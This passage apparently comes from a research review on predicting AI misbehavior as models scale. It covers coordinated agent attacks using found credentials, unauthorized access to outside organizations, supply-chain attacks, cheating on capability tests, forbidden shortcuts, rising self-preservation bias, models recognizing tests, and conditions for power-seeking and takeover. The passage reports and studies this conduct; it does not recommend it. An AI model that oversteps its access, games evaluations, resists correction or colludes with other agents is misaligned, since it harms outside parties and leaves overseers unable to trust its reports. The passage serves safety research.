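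The board also let a plan outlast the agent that started it. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer became the coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it. Agents also learned from one another what happened after a submission, which no agent could observe itself because submitting ended its run. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

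Progress did not increase in proportion to the number of agents. They duplicated work and overwrote one another's files, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when the investigation period ended. This account may overstate how well they worked together, because Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models involved and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

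Adding agents allows more attempts, as a larger search budget does. Communication lets a joint plan run longer but doesn't change how heavily any one agent weighs the distant future. Measuring these effects would require running the same tasks with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with and without communication between them.

### When cheating changes the capability score

Plotting misconduct against capability requires measuring the two separately, which can fail when a model cheats on capability tests. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Another way of scoring the runs with cheating gave 71 hours.

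Suppose, as an example of how such a spread can arise, that on tasks of a certain length a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 25% and fails in 35%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the researchers discard the runs with cheating, and 65% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks are longer than the horizon under the first rule and shorter than it under the other two. If the success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can change the horizon a lot.

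For Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, so the scoring rule could matter more than the difference between two model generations. When cheating counts as success, models that cheat more get higher capability estimates, so misconduct will appear to grow with capability even if honest ability is unchanged. Counting cheating as failure lowers those models' estimates, which could hide a real increase.

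Limits on computation also distort measurements of capability. AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

### Rates without a common denominator

The participation rate in the Hugging Face incident depends on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of those launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The first figure depends largely on how many agents discovered the board, while the second describes what agents did after discovering it. Similarly, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, but estimating either model's tendency to take part would require knowing how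 many copies of each OpenAI launched.

Anthropic has come closest to a systematic count. After its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during security tests, it scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic reports that the review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This result isn't comparable to AISI's 10 runs in 122, because every AISI agent had a hacking task and an open connection, whereas a transcript can contain a web address even if the agent had no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. In all four of Anthropic's cases, Claude had also been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

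The publicly known cases are also a selected group. AISI discovered its incident because unusual data transfers triggered an alarm, and less conspicuous violations might not have. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. The seven questions that OpenAI and the researchers agreed on for the Hugging Face investigation did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. A yearly rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect better monitoring, greater openness or more agents in use.

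Stronger models also tend to receive harder tasks and wider access, so opportunity grows with capability. AISI's case is slightly stronger evidence that the newer models behaved differently under similar conditions, because AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier generations too and had not anticipated anything this severe. However, AISI was still auditing its older evaluations for comparable behavior when it published its report.

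## What can be extrapolated to stronger systems

To predict how a stronger system will behave, researchers have to extend a trend beyond the models they have tested. This is risky because smooth improvement in a skill can make a new behavior appear within one or two model generations. A test with a few hundred runs can also miss behavior that would occur thousands of times in wide use.

### Plans in which every step has to work

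An unauthorized plan, such as an attack on another company's software, usually has several steps that must all succeed. If the steps succeed independently and the agent can't recover from a mistake, the plan succeeds with probability r^k, where r is the probability that each step succeeds and k is the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | 10-step plan succeeds | 100-step plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
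| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A ten-step plan succeeds about 11% of the time if each step is 80% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. Recovering from mistakes can matter even more. If the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, 80% reliability per step becomes 96%, and the plan succeeds 66% of the time.

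This may partly explain the rise in completed supply-chain attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, from 6.3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If both models had attempted a ten-step attack in every run, success rates of 76% and 88% per step would have produced those figures. The actual number of steps and attempts may be quite different, but a moderate gain in skill could account for a large gain in completed attacks.

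### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On a test of word meanings in context, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in design.

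Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. In their model, the error on each token falls smoothly as the network grows, and an answer counts only if all of its L tokens are right. The chance of a correct answer is then about

e^(−L(c/N)^a),

where N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants. If a is 0.5, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% as the network grows about 480-fold, whatever the length of the answer. A longer answer moves this rise to larger networks without making it any steeper on a logarithmic axis. The rise can still look like a jump if researchers test only a few sizes or ask too few questions. A model that gets 0.5% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time.

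Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they asked more questions, they found that even the small models got some answers entirely right. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

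Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets full credit if it rates the correct option highest and none otherwise. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models by the probability assigned to each option, the jumps disappeared. They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities are artifacts, not that language models can't have them.

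Later experiments found thresholds that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam and math questions, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared when the researchers rescored two of these tests with continuous measures. As the loss fell further, performance improved gradually rather than jumping.

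Chance in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers, each from a different random start, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, even under a continuous score. Someone who trained only one network at each size could find either a jump or a smooth rise. The average over many networks changed more gradually because the share of successful networks grew with size. However, the first successes appeared abruptly, once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer.

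Zhao and colleagues also partly reset and retrained Qwen2.5 language models 80 times each. The 0.5-billion-parameter version relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions in only some runs, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version did so in nearly all of them. Similar random variation between training runs could also affect the network sizes at which Pan and colleagues saw phase transitions, although the difference between a parked car and a merging one doesn't depend on the score used.

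This evidence fits the conclusion of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, that the choice of score explains some but not all reported transitions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a reported transition is more credible if it persists when the score, test questions and prompt are changed, and if researchers can identify its mechanism. Training loss falls predictably as models grow, but *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports much less success in predicting specific abilities.

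### Why harm can still jump

If a harm is all-or-nothing, Schaeffer was too optimistic in telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that the results could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. A supply-chain attack that completes nine of its ten steps plants no malicious code, so the share of attacks completed is the right measure of that harm, even though it has a threshold. A jump in that share is a real jump in damage, regardless of how the reliability of each step changed.

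A finer score is still useful because it gives earlier warning. If evaluators measure reliability per step and see it rise from 80% to 90%, they can calculate how often a model would complete the whole task at 95% or 99% before any model gets there. But they have to know the steps in advance. If they assume ten steps, they will predict an 11% success rate at 80% reliability, but an agent that finds a four-step route to the same goal will succeed 41% of the time.

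### What zero cases can rule out

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each of *Instrumental Choices*. A model that takes shortcuts in 1.8% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in 168 independent runs. At 95% confidence, each model's true rate could therefore be as high as 1.8%, or about 18,000 in a million similar runs. A developer would need about 30,000 runs without a shortcut to lower this limit to one in 10,000, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

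The 1.8% limit applies only if agents are blocked about as often as they were in the study. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route in only 21 of each model's 168 runs, three for each of the seven jobs. Finding no cases in 21 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, so a company whose agents often get stuck should use that limit instead. Even 13% may be too low, because three attempts at the same job provide less information than single attempts at three different jobs.

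### Forecasting rare behavior from probabilities

Two models with no recorded cases can differ in how close they came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast behavior that a small test doesn't reveal. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer would show the behavior. They then estimated how the highest probability would grow with the number of queries, using the rule

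−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They fitted the constants C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The logarithm of the probability has halved over a tenfold increase in queries, so the rule predicts 10% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 32% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no cases.

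Jones and colleagues first forecast whether Claude models would reveal how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

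They also forecast power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy its parameters or important information elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions that offered one misaligned action and one acceptable one, under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as sales or medical assistant. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need forecasts for cases where no prompt in the small test made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases the gap between the methods was smaller, with errors of 14 points and 18 points.

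The method assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the highest probabilities follow the fitted rule. People who adapt their requests to get around a model's safeguards would violate the first assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test. They warn that multiple-choice answers may not match behavior in open-ended work. Most importantly for scaling, their forecasts are for one unchanged model answering more queries, not for a stronger model.

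Applying the method to agents would also take more computing power. Researchers can often calculate the probability of a short answer directly, but to estimate how often an agent takes over an account, they would have to repeat whole runs. Even with short answers, one of the tests that relied on repetition sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

### What breaks a fitted trend

Forecasts across model generations have even less data behind them. The rate of unrequested supply-chain attacks rose from 6.3% for OpenAI's Sol to 29.2% for Astra. Adding the same number of percentage points again gives a forecast of 52% for OpenAI's next model. Adding the same amount in log-odds gives 72%, and multiplying by the same factor gives an impossible 135%. Two rates are too few to tell whether 52% or 72% is the better forecast, and both assume that OpenAI changes nothing else that matters.

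A forecast can fail when new opportunities arise, even if the model stays the same. In the Hugging Face incident, most agents on the message board joined the attack only after one of them had found working credentials. Even a carefully fitted trend from tests without such an opportunity would not have predicted this.

Changes in training can break trends in both ability and tendency. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tests where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, possibly because PaLM's training data was better. Tendencies can also change quickly, as when the self-preservation bias of OpenAI's models tripled between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

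A trend can also mislead when developers train against the behavior it measures. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of runs both on a public benchmark and in other work. Training on tasks like those in the benchmark might lower the benchmark rate to 1% but the rate elsewhere only to 7%. The published trend would show a tenfold improvement, most of which doesn't carry over to other work. Evaluators can check for this with private tasks that no developer has used in training, but developers can train against each result the evaluators report.

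### Evaluation awareness and model size

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make measured misbehavior fall across generations while actual misbehavior rises. Suppose models never misbehave when they recognize a test, and their rate of misbehavior in ordinary use doubles with each generation, from 2% to 4% to 8%. If the three generations recognize 0%, 50% and 90% of tests, the measured rates are 2%, 2% and 0.8%. In AISI's simulation, however, awareness could have raised the measured rate.

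Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a probe, a simple measurement of one pattern in a model's internal activity, to separate prompts that resemble tests from prompts that resemble ordinary use. Across four model families, each model's best probe separated the two kinds of prompts better in larger models, a trend the researchers described as a power law. Alibaba's Qwen models didn't follow the trend, and the researchers excluded them, partly because earlier studies suggested that those models had seen benchmark material in training.

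Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, points out that this study usually covered only one or two sizes per family. He applied nearly the same method to more sizes and found no smooth rise. The table shows his results for two families. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often each model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test.

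| Model | Parameters | Best probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

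In Gemma 2, the larger models were worse at recognizing tests on both measures. In Qwen 2.5, the two measures conflicted: the models with the highest probe scores did slightly worse than guessing when asked. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. Awareness may still grow with size in other families, but these results rule out a single trend that forecasters could apply to any model.

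Both studies report the score of each model's best layer, chosen using the same 400 prompts that determine the score. This inflates every model's score somewhat by chance, and usually inflates larger models' scores more because they have more layers to choose from. A good probe score also doesn't establish that the model uses the information. All the models are small by the standards of 2026, so we can't infer from either trend how often the strongest systems recognize a test.

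Model transcripts provide some evidence about newer systems. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the 1,680 transcripts from *Instrumental Choices* and found 11 in which a model clearly indicated that it might be in a test. The model took no shortcut in ten of these. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a safety test and took the shortcut anyway. Eleven cases are too few to show whether awareness changed behavior, and the search could not detect models that recognized the test but didn't mention it.

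### Which conditions for power-seeking rise with capability

In a later essay, Carlsmith lists three groups of conditions for an AI system to seek power on a scale that could threaten human control. The agency conditions require it to plan, to act on its plans and to consider options that involve gaining power against its developers' wishes. The motivation conditions require it to care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. The incentive conditions require it to judge that seeking power is better, all things considered, than its best alternative. Greater capability affects these conditions to different degrees.

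| Condition | Does capability raise it by itself? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Able to plan and carry plans through | Mostly | Tools and length of training tasks |
| Acts on its own plans | Partly | Training and how developers use the model |
| Considers unauthorized options | Partly | Whether training leads it to ignore them |
| Cares about outcomes | No | Training objective |
| Cares about them over a long enough period | No | Length of tasks and side effects of training |
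| Likely to succeed | Yes | Security, monitoring and rivals |
| Values power more than its best alternative | No | Training, and what it can get by permitted means |
| Willing to use the necessary means and risk failure | No | Training and penalties for failure |

Carlsmith expects developers to satisfy most of the agency and motivation conditions because customers want systems that can run a company or do a week of programming. He is less sure about the time horizon. Many useful tasks finish too quickly for acquiring resources on a large scale to help, but it might help with a longer task, such as growing a company over five years. Training could also produce a longer horizon by accident, for example if a model interprets "avoid harm" to include harm in the distant future.

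He considers the incentive conditions much less certain, even for superintelligent agents. Suppose an agent values a successful power grab at 100 points and loses 50 if it fails. It gets 30 points from doing its job as usual, and its dislike of the lying or stealing involved costs it I points whether or not it succeeds. If p is its chance of success, the attempt is worth more than the job when

100p − 50(1 − p) − I > 30.

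With I = 20, the agent makes the attempt once p exceeds 67%. With I = 50, p must exceed 87%, and with I = 80, no chance of success is high enough. An agent whose chance rises from 50% to 70% as it becomes more capable would therefore switch abruptly to making the attempt if I = 20, but would not switch in the other two cases. Carlsmith adds that a very capable agent may have many routes and could pick one it has little objection to. In this example, greater capability would then lower I as well as raise p.

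His conditions apply to large-scale power-seeking. An agent that moves another team's cloud credits to finish a job needs only a short planning horizon and little ambition, so more violations of this kind don't show that the conditions for seeking control over people are also becoming more common.

### Which forecasts the data can support

| Forecast | Support from current data | What it requires |
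|---|---|---|
| A model of intermediate size in a well-sampled family will have an intermediate rate | Supported, with caution | Same training, several sizes and, ideally, several runs per size |
| A model that has completed an attack can complete similar ones | Supported | Similar access and targets |
| A model with no cases has a rate below a stated limit | Supported | The same model, with a similar mix of tasks |
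| A model's worst behavior over 100,000 queries will match a forecast from 1,000 | Needs further assumptions | Same kinds of query and a tail that follows the fitted rule |
| The next generation will continue the trend of the last two | Needs further assumptions | Similar training, opportunities and awareness of tests |
| Longer planning will make deployed agents seek more resources | Needs further assumptions | Goals that resources would serve, and a way to get them |
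| The change will be gradual, or abrupt, in stronger systems | Not supported | – |
| A low rate in tests means a low rate in every deployment | Not supported | – |
| Rates of small violations predict the chance of an attempted takeover | Not supported | – |

Even interpolation can go wrong. If Manek had tested only the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models, a straight line between their probe scores on a logarithmic axis would have given about 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its actual score was 0.690, the lowest in the family.

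Lower bounds on ability are firmer than upper bounds because one success is enough to establish them. A model that fails a test might have succeeded with a better prompt, more attempts or a larger budget. Extending a lower bound to a successor model also assumes that the developer hasn't removed the ability or blocked its use.

### An experiment that varies only the budget

A more informative experiment would fix an agent's goal and opportunities and change only how much it can think. Researchers could run a language model with fixed parameters at six reasoning budgets, doubling from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Every run would use the same tools, action limit and neutral instructions, with no request to "think harder" at the larger budgets. The workspace could resemble the one in *Instrumental Choices*, with the official route blocked and three versions of each task.

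| Version | What a rise with the budget would suggest |
|---|---|
| The shortcut is forbidden but would finish the job | More instrumental behavior, greater ability to find the shortcut, or both |
| The shortcut is forbidden and useless | More exploration or carelessness, since nothing is gained |
| The instructions tell the model to find and use the shortcut | Greater ability |

*Instrumental Choices* includes a variant with a useless shortcut, but it allows the model to use that shortcut, so the version that forbids it would be new. Suppose that as the model thinks for longer, shortcut-taking rises from 5% to 10% in the first version and stays flat in the second. If the model's ability to find and use the shortcut, measured in the third version, also doubled from 40% to 80%, ability could account for the whole increase. If ability stayed at 80% throughout, the increase would reflect a change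 in what the model chooses to do.

A fall might mean that extra reasoning reminded the model of the policy, or that it gave the model more chances to recognize the test. Researchers could look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning and internal activity, then repeat the tasks without the most obvious clues.

Detecting a rise in the rate of the behavior from 5% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 435 independent runs at each of two planning budgets, or about 2,600 runs to test one version at six budgets. The runs should cover many different tasks, because repeating a few would overstate the evidence. Researchers should plot each task separately before averaging to find out whether the change is gradual or abrupt.

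The same design would work for a planning program, with its search budget in place of the reasoning budget. Researchers could write the goal as a reward function, so they would know exactly what the agent was trying to achieve. The point at which resources become worthwhile depends on the goal, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many reward functions, including some for goals that resources don't help achieve.
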